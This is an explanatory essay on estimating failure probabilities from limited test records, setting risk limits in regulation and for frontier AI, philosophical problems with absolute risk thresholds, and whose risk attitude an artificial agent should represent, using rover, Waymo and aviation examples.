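In the rover examples so far, the operator knew the chance of loss on each crossing and only had to decide how much risk to accept. Real operators usually have to estimate that chance from a limited record, so two people with the same record can disagree about whether a plan meets the limit.

### The average estimate and the upper bound

Suppose rovers of one design have made 300 crossings without a loss. The operator allows at most a 0.5% chance of loss per crossing, an equal share of the 5% limit for ten crossings. The record is encouraging, but a design with a true loss rate of 0.5% per crossing would still complete 300 crossings without a loss about 22% of the time.

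One way to estimate the rate is to start from a uniform prior, which treats every rate from 0% to 100% as equally likely, and apply Bayes' rule. The average rate is then 1/302, or 0.33%, which meets the limit.

A more cautious operator could use a 95% upper confidence bound. This is the rate at which a record this clean would have only a 5% chance of occurring:

(1 − p)³⁰⁰ = 0.05, so p = 0.99%

Since the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, the bound after n trials without a failure is close to 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. Here the bound is about twice the limit, and the rovers would need 598 crossings without a loss to bring the bound down to 0.5%.

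The answer also depends on the confidence level. *Driving to Safety*, Kalra and Paddock's report for the research organisation RAND, mentions that the car industry sometimes uses a 50% level for vehicle components. At that level, the bound after 300 safe crossings is 0.23%, lower than the average estimate. A limit on an estimated rate therefore needs a stated confidence level as well as a failure event and a horizon.

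A 95% bound on the rate is different in principle from a 95% probability that the rate is below that bound, because a probability for the rate requires a prior (Zhao, Robu and colleagues, *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing*, 2020). With a uniform prior, the two give almost the same numbers. That operator would be 95% sure that the rate is below 0.99%, and 78% sure that it is below 0.5%.

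For a single crossing, the average is the right number if the operator trusts the prior, because it is the probability of loss given everything the operator knows. But the prior strongly affects the average when there are no failures. The Jeffreys prior, another standard choice, gives an average of 0.17%, half as much.

### An unknown rate links the crossings

Suppose a route's chance of loss per crossing is either 0 or 2%, and the operator considers these equally likely. The average is 1%, the same as for the short route. But the chance of losing the rover over ten crossings is ½(1 − 0.98¹⁰), or 9.1%, compared with 9.6% when the chance per crossing is known to be 1%.

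The total is lower because the operator no longer treats the crossings as independent. Each safe crossing is evidence for the lower rate. After ten of them, the probability that the rate is 2% has fallen from 50% to 45%, so the estimated risk of the next crossing is 0.9% instead of 1%. Under the subtraction rule for risk budgets, survival doesn't restore the budget the rover has already used, but each later crossing uses less of what remains.

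Uncertainty about a shared failure rate makes large losses more likely in a fleet. Suppose 100 rovers each cross once. If the rate is known to be 1%, the expected number of losses is one, and the chance of losing four or more is 1.8%. If the rate is equally likely to be 0 or 2% for all of them, the expected number is still one, but the chance of losing four or more is 7.1%, because a bad design affects every rover. This is a good reason to use an upper bound on the rate when one estimate will govern many vehicles, even if the average would be adequate for one.

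Ten safe crossings are weak evidence here because they would be likely at either rate. The operator would need 146 to be 95% sure that the rate is 0.

### How many miles without a death?

By the rule of three, a limit ten times as strict needs ten times as many trials. Kalra and Paddock used this to ask how far driverless cars would have to travel to prove themselves on the road. With F for the highest acceptable failure rate per mile and C for the confidence level, the number of miles without a failure is

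n = ln(1 − C) / ln(1 − F)

The United States had 1.09 traffic deaths per 100 million miles driven in 2013. To show with 95% confidence that a fleet of cars has a death rate no higher than that, the fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance.

| What the test has to show | Deaths (1.09 per 100 million miles) | Reported injuries (77) | Reported crashes (190) |
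| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rate no higher than the human one, with no failures in the test | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| The rate itself, to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| Rate 20% lower than the human one | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

The first row is a lower bound because it assumes a perfect record. The last row gives the test an 80% chance of detecting a real 20% improvement in the death rate. For a 5% improvement, the distance rises to 215 billion miles. Ladkin (2025), in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, notes that two aerospace papers, one by Butler and Finelli and one by Littlewood and Strigini, preceded this work by almost 25 years.

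A decade later, the driverless taxi company Waymo has come close to the smallest mileage figure for deaths, reporting 220.6 million miles without a human driver through March 2026. But according to the Arizona Daily Star's *Data: Waymo robotaxis in Phoenix crash less than humans*, a motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo car in September 2025, fell, and died after another car hit him. The human benchmark counts deaths regardless of fault, so this one should count too. With one death, the same method requires about 435 million miles.

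The evidence on less severe outcomes is much stronger. Waymo's figures imply about three crashes with serious or fatal injuries, compared with about 50 for average human drivers in the same areas. A car that avoids nearly all serious crashes probably also kills fewer people than human drivers do, but that inference depends on a judgement about how crashes happen, and the death count alone can't establish it. Waymo also collected most of this evidence by carrying passengers, so the public bore the risk while the evidence was being gathered.

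Zhao and colleagues reduce the required test distance by using what engineers know beforehand. Their assessor states only one belief, such as 90% confidence that the car is a hundred times safer than a human driver. Of the many priors that fit this belief, the method uses the least favourable. That prior puts the other 10% on a death rate just above the human one, which is the hardest unsafe rate to rule out. The odds that the car is safe then start at 9 to 1, and raising them to the 19 to 1 needed for 95% confidence takes 69 million miles without a death.

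An assessor with only 10% initial confidence needs 476 million miles of testing, more than RAND's figure. The method's reliability depends on the evidence for the initial belief, which might come from simulations or from checks on a simple backup system that can stop the car. If an assessor is 90% sure only because the company says so, cutting 200 million miles of testing is unjustified.

### When conditions change

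All these calculations assume a constant failure rate. Zhao and colleagues point out that developers update the software during testing, and that a fatal crash would probably lead to a redesign. The miles driven before the redesign would be evidence about a different car. They suggest that a constant rate may still be a reasonable first approximation if most of the car's reliability comes from a separate safety system that the updates don't change.

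New places raise the same problem. In Atlanta, Waymo had no serious crashes in 5.4 million miles, where the human benchmark implies about 1.2. A car no safer than the benchmark would have no serious crashes over that distance about 30% of the time. Crashes causing any injury provide stronger evidence, because there were about 5 where the benchmark implies 36. An Insurance Institute for Highway Safety study, summarised in ConsumerAffairs' *Waymo driverless cars crash less often than human drivers, IIHS study finds*, found that Waymo's rate of crashes serious enough to report to police was 76% below the human rate in Phoenix and 4% above it in Austin, though the Austin sample was small. Millions of miles on city streets also provided little evidence about problems on freeways. In May 2026, Waymo paused its freeway service in several cities to fix how its cars handle construction sites, according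 to the Arizona Daily Star.

Suppose the rover's next crossing is on unfamiliar ground. The operator thinks there is an 80% chance that the old average of 0.33% still applies and a 20% chance that the rate is 3%. The average is now 0.86%, which exceeds the 0.5% limit. Even an unlimited number of safe crossings on the old ground could lower it only to 0.6%, so the operator needs evidence from the new ground.

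### Testing until the limit appears to be met

Suppose the operator replaces any rover lost in testing and keeps testing until the 95% upper bound on the loss rate drops below 0.5%. That takes 598 crossings with no losses, about 950 with one, about 1,260 with two, and about 1,550 with three. If the true rate is exactly 0.5%, the design has a 5% chance of wrongly passing the first of these checks. Because a design that fails the first check can still pass a later one, the overall chance of passing at least one of the four is about 11%.

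The more often an experimenter computes ordinary confidence sets as data arrive, the more likely it is that at least one of them excludes the true value. *Anytime-Valid Inference for Multinomial Count Data* (2020) points out that if the experimenter keeps going, eventually no value lies in all of the sets, not even the true one. The paper proposes sequential methods to prevent this.

A confidence sequence lets the operator check the estimate after every crossing and stop whenever the result is good enough. An ordinary 95% interval has a 95% chance of containing the true rate at one sample size fixed in advance. *Confidence Horizons* (2026) explains that a 95% confidence sequence has a 95% chance of containing the true rate at every sample size simultaneously.

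*Game-theoretic statistics and safe anytime-valid inference* (2022) describes a general way to build one, which is easiest to understand as a bet. A bettor starts with $1 and bets at fair odds that the loss rate is 0.1%, against the claim that it is 0.5%. Each safe crossing multiplies the money by 0.999/0.995, and each loss multiplies it by 0.1/0.5, or a fifth. If the true rate is 0.5% or more, the bettor can't expect to gain, and the chance of ever reaching $20 is at most 5%. The operator can therefore reject the claim as soon as the money reaches $20, however many times anyone has checked the total.

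With this protection, the bettor needs 747 crossings instead of 598 to reach $20 without a loss, and about 1,150 instead of 950 with one loss. The bet works best if the true rate is near the 0.1% that the bettor guessed. *Time-uniform, nonparametric, nonasymptotic confidence sequences* (2018) discusses methods that spread the money over many guesses instead of relying on one.

The average from Bayes' rule doesn't depend on why testing stopped, so an operator who uses it doesn't need to correct for that. However, if the prior was too optimistic, the average may be too, and a team that stops as soon as the results look favourable collects less data to offset the prior.

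### Requiring safety under every plausible model

The operator can also require a plan to meet the limit under every probability model that seems plausible. This is a distributionally robust chance constraint. With U for the set of models and Δ for the limit,

max over P in U of P(failure) ≤ Δ

The planner in *Distinguish or Homogenize* applies such a constraint to the models that still fit its observations. As with a coherent risk measure, the worst distribution in the set determines the result.

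Suppose the rover's short route has an estimated 1% chance of loss but could have 1.5%, and the long route has an estimated 0.1% but could have 0.2%. At the higher rates, a plan with three short crossings has a 5.8% chance of loss, so the 5% limit allows only two short crossings instead of the four allowed under the estimates. If the estimates are correct, this reduction lowers the rover's average gain from 86.6 points to 83.3.

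The safety margin can be much larger when the set of possible distributions is large. With normally distributed depth errors, the submarine in the earlier example needed a margin of about 28 metres for a 0.25% risk. If all that is known about the errors is that they average zero and have a standard deviation of 10 metres, the planner has to allow for the worst distribution that fits, and the margin rises to 200 metres. For a 2% risk, it rises from 21 metres to 70.

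A 200-metre margin would defeat the purpose of most surveys near the seafloor. The worst distribution is also strange, with an error that is nearly always tiny but occasionally exactly 200 metres. Operators who know anything about the errors should use that knowledge to narrow the set of distributions. If the set is too narrow, however, it may exclude the true distribution, and the risk limit is then no longer guaranteed to hold.

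### Limiting the share of bad futures

An ordinary chance constraint averages over everything the agent might observe later. Zhitnikov and Indelman (2023), in *Risk Aware Adaptive Belief-dependent Probabilistically Constrained Continuous POMDP Planning*, object that this hides how the risk differs between one future and another. They use two numbers instead. In the version for collision avoidance, δ is the probability of being safe that the agent's belief state must show at every step, and ε is the largest probability of ending up in a future that breaks this requirement:

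P( P(safe at step i | belief at step i) ≥ δ for every step i ) ≥ 1 − ε

This is similar to choosing between an average estimate and an upper bound. The average constraint limits the mean risk over possible future beliefs, while ε sets how much of the distribution of those risks must be acceptable.

The earlier rover has a 10% chance of finding loose rock, where attempting the sample carries a 50% chance of loss. On clear ground, the shortcut carries a 5% chance of loss. In this example, δ is 95%, and whichever choice the rover makes counts as a single step.

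| Limit | What the rover may do | Average gain | Chance of loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Average risk of at most 5% | Attempt the sample | 5.0 | 5.0% |
| δ = 95%, ε = 0 | Take the shortcut | 1.8 | 4.5% |
| δ = 95%, ε = 10% | Both | 6.8 | 9.5% |

With ε at zero, the rover gives up most of its gain to keep every future acceptable, while at 10% it takes almost twice the risk that the average limit allows. Because ε controls how often a future may be bad but not how bad it may be, the rover could face certain loss on loose rock and still meet the constraint. An operator who allows a positive ε should therefore also limit the overall risk.

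Zhitnikov and Indelman report that in simulations their planner ran much faster than a chance-constrained baseline and performed equally well on collisions. The planner can accept or reject an action as soon as the sampled futures are enough to decide, without the further check that RAO\* needs.

### Checking forecasts against results

An operator can test a planner's predicted failure rate against actual losses. If the planner predicts a 4.5% chance of losing the rover on each of 200 independent missions, the operator should expect to lose about nine rovers. If the prediction were right, the chance of losing 16 or more would be about 2%.

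Zhao and colleagues ran this kind of check on 51 months of Waymo's test data. They fitted several models to how often human drivers took over from the car, compared each model's forecasts with what happened next, and used the errors to correct later forecasts. They prefer this to trusting any one model in advance. Takeovers are frequent enough to make the check possible, but they are a poor measure of safety, since drivers who come to trust the car may step in less often when they should.

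Systems that keep changing after release need continued checks. In *CENTRY*, Banerjee and Raju (2026) propose a monitor that treats an AI system's risk as a hidden quantity, updates its estimate of that risk when the system behaves unexpectedly, and restricts the system to keep the estimated risk within a budget. They prove that the budget holds under stated assumptions, but an operator would still have to test those assumptions against actual harm.

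They also describe a method by Zhang and colleagues that computes a lower bound on a system's risk, valid at every time, and uses it to detect harmful changes. A lower bound suits an alarm because it limits false alarms, but permission to operate requires an upper bound. After 300 safe crossings, the rover's upper bound is still above 0.5% and its lower bound is zero. An operator who waits for an alarm would let the rover continue, while one who requires proof of safety would keep testing.

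## How high to set the limit

The operator of the rover with ten crossings chose a 5% limit, but the planning methods would work as well with 1% or 20%. Choosing the limit is a separate problem, and it is harder when a failure can kill people who had no say in the decision. Regulators have set such limits for decades, using several quite different methods.

### Weighing safety against its cost

A regulator can start from what people will pay to be safer. Suppose each of 100,000 people would pay $142 to remove a 1-in-100,000 chance of dying this year. Together they would pay $14.2 million, and on average one fewer of them would die. Economists call this total the value of a statistical life. The US Department of Transportation uses $14.2 million for analyses with a base year of 2025, up from $9.1 million for 2012.

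The figure applies to small risks spread over many people. It isn't the amount anyone would pay to save a particular person or accept in exchange for certain death.

A regulator can use this value to work out when extra safety stops being worth its cost. Suppose a driverless truck has a 1-in-10,000 chance of killing someone each year, and its owner could add two safety measures, one after the other.

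| Measure | Annual chance of a death afterwards | Value of the reduction per year | Cost per year |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Better brakes | 1 in 100,000 | $1,278 | $500 |
| Second radar | 1 in 1,000,000 | $128 | $500 |

The brakes are worth buying but the radar isn't, so the acceptable risk is 1 in 100,000. If the radar cost only $100 a year, it would be worth buying too, and the acceptable risk would be 1 in a million. The calculation derives the limit from a price on risk, which a penalty for losing the rover also sets.

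This works well for choosing between road improvements, where roughly the same people pay, benefit and face the danger. It is less convincing when one group benefits and another bears the risk. The expected number of deaths is the same for one worker with a 1% annual chance of death as for 10,000 neighbours with a 1-in-a-million chance each, but most people would worry more about the worker.

In *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024), Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung reviewed limits in several industries and found that few regulators do this kind of calculation systematically. Shipping regulators are an exception. They took aviation as a model and estimated aviation's economic benefit per death, using company revenue to measure the benefit. This measure would leave out any benefit that doesn't appear in a company's accounts, such as a scientific discovery.

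### Bands of tolerable risk

Britain's Health and Safety Executive sets a fixed limit on risk and also weighs costs. For a member of the public living near a nuclear plant, an annual risk of death above 1 in 10,000 is unacceptable, whatever it would cost to reduce it. For workers, the upper limit is 1 in 1,000. A risk below 1 in a million is broadly acceptable. For risks in between, the operator must make the risk "as low as reasonably practicable", which means adding safety measures until the next one would cost grossly more than it is worth.

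With better brakes, the truck has a risk of 1 in 100,000, which puts it in the middle band. The second radar costs about four times what it is worth. On a plain comparison of costs and benefits, the owner should leave it out. Under the British rule, the owner must buy it unless four times counts as "grossly" more.

Koessler and colleagues report that critics say the rule is vague, causes excessive caution and holds back innovation. The rule is vague, but its middle band gives operators a reason to be safer than the upper limit requires.

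Most regulators seem to have copied their limits from other industries or countries, which may be why so many use 1 in a million per year for the risk to one person. They agree much less about accidents that kill many people at once. For an accident with 1,000 deaths, a British body that regulates the transport of dangerous substances treats an annual chance of 1 in 10,000 as unacceptable and 1 in a million as acceptable. The Swiss environment office, which deals with fixed installations and tunnels, sets the same two limits at 1 in a billion and 1 in 100 billion, which makes them 100,000 times stricter. The differences between the activities can hardly explain so large a gap.

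### Targets per hour of flight

In American civil aviation, a failure that would prevent an aircraft from continuing to fly and landing safely should have a probability of at most 1 in a billion per flight hour.

Engineers derived this number from accident records. Older aircraft had about one serious accident per million flight hours, and faults in the aircraft's own systems caused about a tenth of them. Engineers therefore aimed for at most one such accident per 10 million hours in new designs. They assumed that an aircraft has about 100 possible system failures that could cause a serious accident, which was a convenient guess, and gave each an equal share of the risk, or 1 in a billion per flight hour. Equal shares are the simplest kind of risk allocation.

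Separate limits are easy to assign to the teams that design each system, but they can leave allowed risk unused. US rules for rocket launches once limited the risk from debris, toxic gas and blast to 30 in a million each. In 2016, regulators replaced these with one limit of 100 in a million for all three together. A launch with a risk of 50 in a million from debris and none from the other two meets the new limit, though it would have exceeded the old limit for debris.

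By the rule of three, a direct test of the aviation target would take three billion flight hours without a failure. Engineers instead calculate the risk from the failure rates of parts they can test. For example, if two independent systems each have a 1-in-100,000 chance of failing in a given hour, the chance that both fail in that hour is 1 in 10 billion.

### Risks that people already accept

In 1969, the engineer Chauncey Starr tried to infer what risks people accept from their behaviour. He compared the benefits of various activities with their death rates per hour of exposure. He concluded that the public accepts risks about 1,000 times greater from voluntary activities, such as skiing, than from involuntary ones with similar benefits. On this view, a machine that endangers passers-by needs a far stricter limit than one that endangers only the person who chose to use it.

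However, people may live with a risk they haven't judged acceptable, because they don't know about it or have no alternative. For example, someone who drives to work because there is no bus hasn't endorsed the death rate on the roads.

A regulator can also compare a new technology with whatever it would replace, as the US nuclear regulator did when it compared nuclear power with coal. For driverless cars, the obvious comparison is with human drivers. Americans drive roughly three trillion miles a year. If driverless cars replaced every human driver and only matched the 2013 rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, they would kill about 33,000 people a year.

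It is reasonable to allow self-driving cars on the road once they are as safe as human drivers, because replacing human drivers would then cause no extra deaths overall. But that level of risk would be a poor permanent limit if making the cars ten times safer turned out to be cheap.

### How the unit changes the limit

The same number can be strict or lax depending on the unit of exposure. The table shows what a limit of one in a million permits for a machine that runs continuously all year.

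| One in a million per | Chance of failure in a year |
| --- | --- |
| Year | 0.0001% |
| Day | 0.04% |
| Hour | 0.9% |
| Minute | 41% |

The choice between time and distance matters too. At an average of 25 miles per hour, human drivers cause about one death per 3.7 million hours. The aviation target allows one catastrophic system failure per 10 million hours, which is about a third as often. But an airliner flying at 500 miles per hour covers five billion miles in that time, while the cars have a death every 92 million miles. Measured by distance, the failures are about 55 times rarer than the deaths. (Neither comparison allows for the number of people who die in each crash.)

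The right unit depends on whose risk the limit is meant to control. A passenger should care about the risk per trip, while someone who lives beside a truck yard should care about the risk per year. If the yard doubles its working hours, a limit per hour lets the neighbor's yearly risk double, but a limit per year forces the owner to make each hour safer.

### Thresholds for advanced AI

In 2024, Koessler and colleagues proposed using such limits for frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose systems. They distinguished three kinds of threshold:

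- A risk threshold limits the likelihood and severity of harm. It might say, for example, that a model must not raise the chance of a cyberattack causing a certain amount of damage by more than a certain number of percentage points.
- A capability threshold describes something a model can do that calls for extra safeguards.
- A compute threshold is an amount of computation used in training. The EU's AI Act uses 10²⁵ operations to identify models that may pose a "systemic risk".

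Computation is the easiest of these to measure, but it is the weakest indicator of harm. Koessler and colleagues recommended that companies set risk thresholds first, use them to work out capability thresholds, and rely mainly on the capability thresholds when deciding whether to release a model.

For example, suppose a regulator lets a new model add at most 1 in 10,000 to the annual chance of a successful biological attack. If ten groups attempt an attack each year, the model may raise each group's chance of success by about 1 in 100,000. The model crosses the capability threshold when its help would raise a group's chance by more than that. If safeguards keep 99% of the groups from getting help, the limit allows an increase of about 1 in 1,000 for a group that does get help.

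But if there are 100 such groups instead of ten, a model exactly at the threshold poses ten times the risk the regulator allows. Nobody has a reliable count of such groups, and there are few past incidents to learn from. This uncertainty is the main reason for relying on capability thresholds, since a company can at least test what its model does.

The limit also needs a time period and a baseline. A one-year period suits business planning but could miss the risk from a weapon that takes several years to develop. Koessler and colleagues note that it is unclear whether a company should measure the added risk against a world without AI or against one that already has its competitors' models. The second baseline gives each company an excuse to be reckless if it assumes that its competitors will be.

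At the time, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had all published policies with capability thresholds, and no company appeared to have a clear limit on the probability of harm. Capabilities have remained central since then. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, calls for risk tiers defined in terms of capabilities and allows developers to add estimates of risk. OpenAI's framework sorts models by capability into levels such as High and Critical, and OpenAI can release a model at the High level once it judges the safeguards sufficient.

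Crossing a capability threshold therefore doesn't have to stop a release. Whether the remaining risk is acceptable depends on how well the safeguards work, and a level's name doesn't give the probability that they will.

A company can also change its own policy. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (February 2026) reports that Anthropic dropped a pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Koessler and colleagues consider regulators the most legitimate bodies to set risk thresholds. A good practical reason to agree is that a company can't relax a regulator's limit under competitive pressure.

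### The two skiers

Limits on single decisions also allow risk to accumulate across decisions. Ten acts that each carry an independent 0.9% chance of disaster all pass a 1% limit, but together they carry an 8.6% chance. If a regulator applied such a limit to each new AI model separately, it could approve ten releases whose total risk was far above the limit.

For the rover, the solution was to set one limit for the whole mission. Some philosophers argue that the problem is more fundamental, because a moral rule can't use a probability threshold without contradicting itself. The best-known argument is in Smith and Jackson's *Absolutist Moral Theories and Uncertainty* (2006).

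They argue against moral absolutism, the view that some acts are wrong however much good they do. Such a view needs a rule for acts that might be of the forbidden kind. A rule against every act with any chance of being that kind would forbid almost everything, while a rule that required certainty would almost never apply.

Treating the forbidden outcome as infinitely bad doesn't help set the limit, because any chance of that outcome is then infinitely bad too. In *How to Model Lexical Priority*, Martin Smith describes a doctor choosing between three medicines that all cure a fatal disease but have a 20%, 1% and 1 in 100 million chance of causing a fatal reaction. The doctor should obviously choose the last, but if a fatal reaction is infinitely bad, the three medicines come out equal.

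A threshold between 0% and 100% looks like a sensible compromise, and the argument is meant to rule it out. Two skiers are heading down a mountain on separate paths. Each will set off an avalanche that kills ten people, and you can stop a skier only by shooting them. You believe that you may kill someone who is trying to murder others, but must never kill someone who endangers them by accident. You don't know which kind of person either skier is. With a threshold of 5%, the argument runs as follows:

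1. Killing an innocent person is wrong however many lives it saves.
2. An act that might kill an innocent person is wrong if the probability is above 5%. Below 5%, it is permissible if it saves enough lives.
3. Each skier has a 4% chance of being innocent, independently of the other, and shooting either one saves ten people.
4. So it is permissible to shoot the first skier whether or not you shoot the second, and to shoot the second whether or not you shoot the first.
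5. If each of two acts is permissible whether or not you do the other, it is permissible to do both.
6. But if you shoot both, the chance of killing at least one innocent person is 1 − 0.96², or 7.8%, so doing both is wrong.

Huemer (2010), in *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk*, explains why the fifth step needs the words "whether or not". A bomb-disposal officer may be able to make a bomb safe by cutting either the red wire or the blue one, but set it off by cutting both. Cutting the red wire is safe only if she leaves the blue one alone, so this case is no exception to the principle. The skiers don't interact in this way, because shooting one has no effect on whether the other is innocent.

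Changing the threshold doesn't help either, because two risks just below any threshold will usually add up to more than it. We also can't avoid judging the two shots together. If you could hit both skiers with one bullet, that single act would carry a 7.8% risk, and it would be odd if firing two bullets were permissible but firing one was not.

### Judging the whole plan

Someone who wants to keep the threshold can reject the fourth step by treating the 5% limit as a risk budget. The first shot uses up 4 of the 5 percentage points, so you may no longer take the second.

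The limit works well for the rover, because there is only one rover to lose and the operator cares about whether it survives the mission. It is harder to accept for the skiers. Once you have saved ten people on the first slope, a second shot would exceed the limit, so ten people die on the second slope, although the case for saving them is just as good. If a second marksman had been there, each of you could have taken one shot and stayed within the limit.

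Huemer tests the idea with criminal trials. Suppose punishing an innocent person is absolutely wrong and the risk threshold is 1%. A court convicts only when the chance of innocence is 1 in 100,000, which is far more cautious than any real court. After about 1,000 convictions, the chance that it has punished at least one innocent person reaches 1%, so it must stop. If it went on to a million, it would almost certainly have punished someone innocent.

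It is also unclear whose convictions should count. If all juries' convictions count, the standard of proof has to rise with each trial anywhere in the country. If only a jury's own convictions count, a jury that has already convicted someone with a 4% chance of innocence might need 99% certainty in its next case, while a new jury needs only 95%.

The trials show that a fixed limit on the chance of even one failure can't suit a system that keeps running. A court could instead limit the share of its convictions that are wrong, or use an allowance that grows each year, like the risk budget for Huang and colleagues' truck. Both are sensible, but an absolutist can't easily accept either, because both allow some wrongful convictions from the start.

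*Morality Under Risk* (Lee-Stronach 2018) discusses Patrick Hawley's version of the reply, in which you first eliminate every option above the threshold and then choose the best of the rest. This rule can eliminate every option. Suppose a doctor must treat 30 patients, and even the better drug has a 10% chance of harming each of them. The chance of harming at least one is about 96%, so with a threshold of 95% no way of treating them all is permissible. Planners such as RAMCP take the least risky option in this case. Hawley's rule could do the same, but the threshold would then no longer be absolute.

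### Counting the risk to each person

Lee-Stronach also describes a reply by Ron Aboodi, Adi Borer and David Enoch. They argue that duties not to harm people come from the rights of individuals, and that the two skiers have no additional right as a group. Each skier faces a 4% chance of a wrongful death, which is below the threshold. On their view, you may therefore shoot both, and the combined 7.8% risk doesn't matter.

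The British limit of 1 in 10,000 per year works similarly, because it protects each member of the public no matter how many others are exposed. The reply also explains why a court can go on convicting people even though it will almost certainly punish someone wrongly, since each defendant's chance of wrongful punishment is small.

The contradiction returns when several acts threaten the same person. If a patient needs three treatments, each may have an acceptable chance of harming her even though the three together do not. The natural solution is to add up the risks to each person over a stated period, as with an annual limit. This again means judging whole plans, but separately for each person.

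Huemer has a more serious objection. Suppose the threshold is 10%, and a soldier can end a war, saving many more lives than it costs, in any of three ways:

- Shoot the enemy leader's brother, who has a 10.1% chance of being an innocent civilian.
- Bomb a building with 500 people inside, who have a 10% chance of all being innocent civilians.
- Let a computer pick one of ten cities at random and destroy it, killing a million innocent civilians.

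The first option breaks the limit because one person faces a risk of 10.1%, but the third doesn't because each city has only a 10% chance of being chosen. If bombing the building were not an option, a soldier who counted only the risk to each person would have to destroy a city instead of shooting one man who is probably a combatant.

This is a decisive objection to using individual risk alone. Regulators avoid the problem by adding a separate limit on accidents that kill many people. This is right in practice, but it means accepting that the total risk matters as well as each person's share.

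### Giving up absolute limits

Huemer concludes that we should give up absolute priorities. If a violation that is sure to occur counts against an act with weight W, a violation with probability p counts with weight p × W. Suppose killing an innocent person is as bad as letting 100 people die. Shooting a skier with a 4% chance of being innocent then counts as four deaths, against ten lives saved. Shooting two such skiers counts as eight deaths, against 20 lives saved. The shots are right whether we judge them separately or together, and the same would hold for any number of skiers.

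The drawback is that enough good can justify anything. With these numbers, you should kill someone you know to be innocent to save 101 people. Huemer replies that W can be high enough to make such cases very rare, and that he sees no evidence for the absolute view over this moderate one.

*Axiological Absolutism and Risk* (Lazar and Lee-Stronach, 2017) defends absolute priorities without infinite values. Its approach suits the view that we should save one life rather than prevent any number of mild headaches, which Lazar calls moderate absolutism in *Limited Aggregation and Risk*. Lazar and Lee-Stronach suppose that each further headache adds less to the total harm, so that the total never passes a ceiling.

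Suppose a life is worth 100 units and headaches can never add up to more than 1 unit. No number of headaches outweighs a life, or even a 2% chance of saving one, which is worth 2 units. A 0.5% chance is worth half a unit, so enough headaches can outweigh it. These values therefore imply a threshold of 1%, so the view doesn't need a separate rule to set one.

Martin Smith objects that this gives different weight to different people's pain, since the millionth headache gets almost none even though it hurts as much as the first.

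Lee-Stronach points out that adding up acts causes a problem here too. Suppose a gift to a headache charity is worth 0.9 units, and the same gift to a malaria charity has a 0.5% chance of saving a life. You give to the headache charity, then receive the same sum again. If the earlier cures count, a second gift to the headache charity adds at most 0.1 units, so you should switch to the malaria charity, but you should stay with the headache charity if each gift is assessed separately.

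Starting afresh also makes paying in 12 instalments worth more than paying at once, although both cure the same headaches. A planner that treated each crossing as a new mission would have the same advantage. The defence therefore needs a principled account of which acts to count together. Lee-Stronach argues that counting all past acts, or none, gives absurd results.

Another defence keeps the absolute priority but ignores risks that are small enough. But whether a risk is small can depend on how finely someone describes it. Suppose you ignore any risk below 1 in a million. A disaster with a chance of 1 in 100,000 might happen in 100 equally likely ways, each with a chance of 1 in 10 million, so you could ignore them all. Barrington (2022), in *Deontological decision theory*, calls this partition sensitivity. Martin Smith's solution is to ignore abnormal outcomes rather than merely improbable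 ones, which means giving up a numerical limit.

Huemer's approach is the easiest to apply consistently, and its main drawback affects people who think that some acts are never justified. An operator who limits the chance of losing a rover doesn't think that. The operator uses the limit to control total risk, so they can set it for the whole mission and change it if it gives bad results.

### Is a sharp cut-off arbitrary?

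Under a 1% limit, a plan with a 0.99% chance of failure passes and one with a 1.01% chance doesn't. The difference between them is unimportant and usually far smaller than the uncertainty in the estimates. The limit is often a round number taken from another industry.

A sharp limit does little harm if it is set at about the right level. For example, the rover's 5% limit rules out a fifth short crossing, but an operator whose penalty for a loss is near 180 points would gain almost nothing from that crossing.

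A badly placed limit does much more harm. If losing the rover is really only as bad as losing 100 points, the best plan is to take the short route all ten times, which scores 85.1 points after the penalty. The 5% limit restricts the rover to a plan that scores 82.1.

The main argument for a simple limit is that other people can check it. An inspector needs to know the failure event, the period and the estimated probability. To check a decision based on a price, the inspector would also have to check the estimated benefits, which usually come from the company that wants to go ahead. Setting a limit in advance also makes it harder for the company to see the estimate and then decide that the risk was acceptable all along.

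Koessler and colleagues warn that companies may then face pressure to lower their risk estimates. A company that calculates a 1.1% risk against a 1% limit can probably get under the limit by adjusting an assumption. They suggest asking separate assessors to estimate each stage of an accident or attack, so that nobody can easily steer the final figure.

They also suggest that crossing a threshold could trigger further tests or a report to the regulator rather than an automatic ban. A regulator with a 1% limit might ask for an independent estimate whenever a company's own figure is above 0.3%. A company could then no longer avoid an independent estimate by trimming its own figure from 1.1% to 0.9%.

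## Whose attitude to risk an artificial agent should act on

A limit on the probability of failure rules out some options but usually leaves several, and an agent's choice among them depends on its attitude to risk. People who act for themselves can use their own attitude. An artificial agent that books flights, invests savings or drives a car acts for other people, who differ in how cautious they are. The company that designs the agent may want a different level of caution from any user, because it decides how thousands of copies will behave.

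### The moral proxy problem

Thoma (2022), in *Risk Imposition by Artificial Agents*, calls the question of whom such an agent stands in for the moral proxy problem. Her argument has these steps:

1. Present artificial agents are not morally responsible for what they do, so each one acts as a proxy for some person or group.
2. That could be the user, or whoever used to make the decision, such as a driver. It could also be a designer or regulator, who controls many agents at once.
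3. A user faces a given kind of risky choice once or rarely. Many people would choose cautiously, which is neither irrational nor immoral.
4. A designer settles thousands of such choices together. If their results are independent, choosing cautiously every time is almost certain to give a worse total, so caution would be unreasonable.
5. The agent can follow only one policy.
6. Someone therefore has to decide whose proxy it is before deciding how cautious to make it.

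Her main example is a computer that sends out a rescue team. The team would save one person for certain at one accident, but at another it would have an even chance of saving three people or nobody. Going to the second accident saves 1.5 people on average, but many of us would choose the certain rescue. Suppose a designer has to fix one rule for 100 such choices. Always taking the certain rescue saves 100 people, while always taking the gamble saves 150 on average and has only about a 1 in 2,300 chance of saving fewer than 100.

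A person who was cautious about a single rescue but bold about 100 would resemble Samuelson's colleague, who refused to bet on one coin toss but wanted to bet on a series. Under expected utility theory, such a mismatch between attitudes to small and large gambles is often inconsistent, but the theory doesn't determine which attitude should change.

Thoma points out that the user and designer of an artificial agent can favor different programs without either being inconsistent. The user has a view about the single choice, the designer has a view about all 100 choices, and both views can be reasonable.

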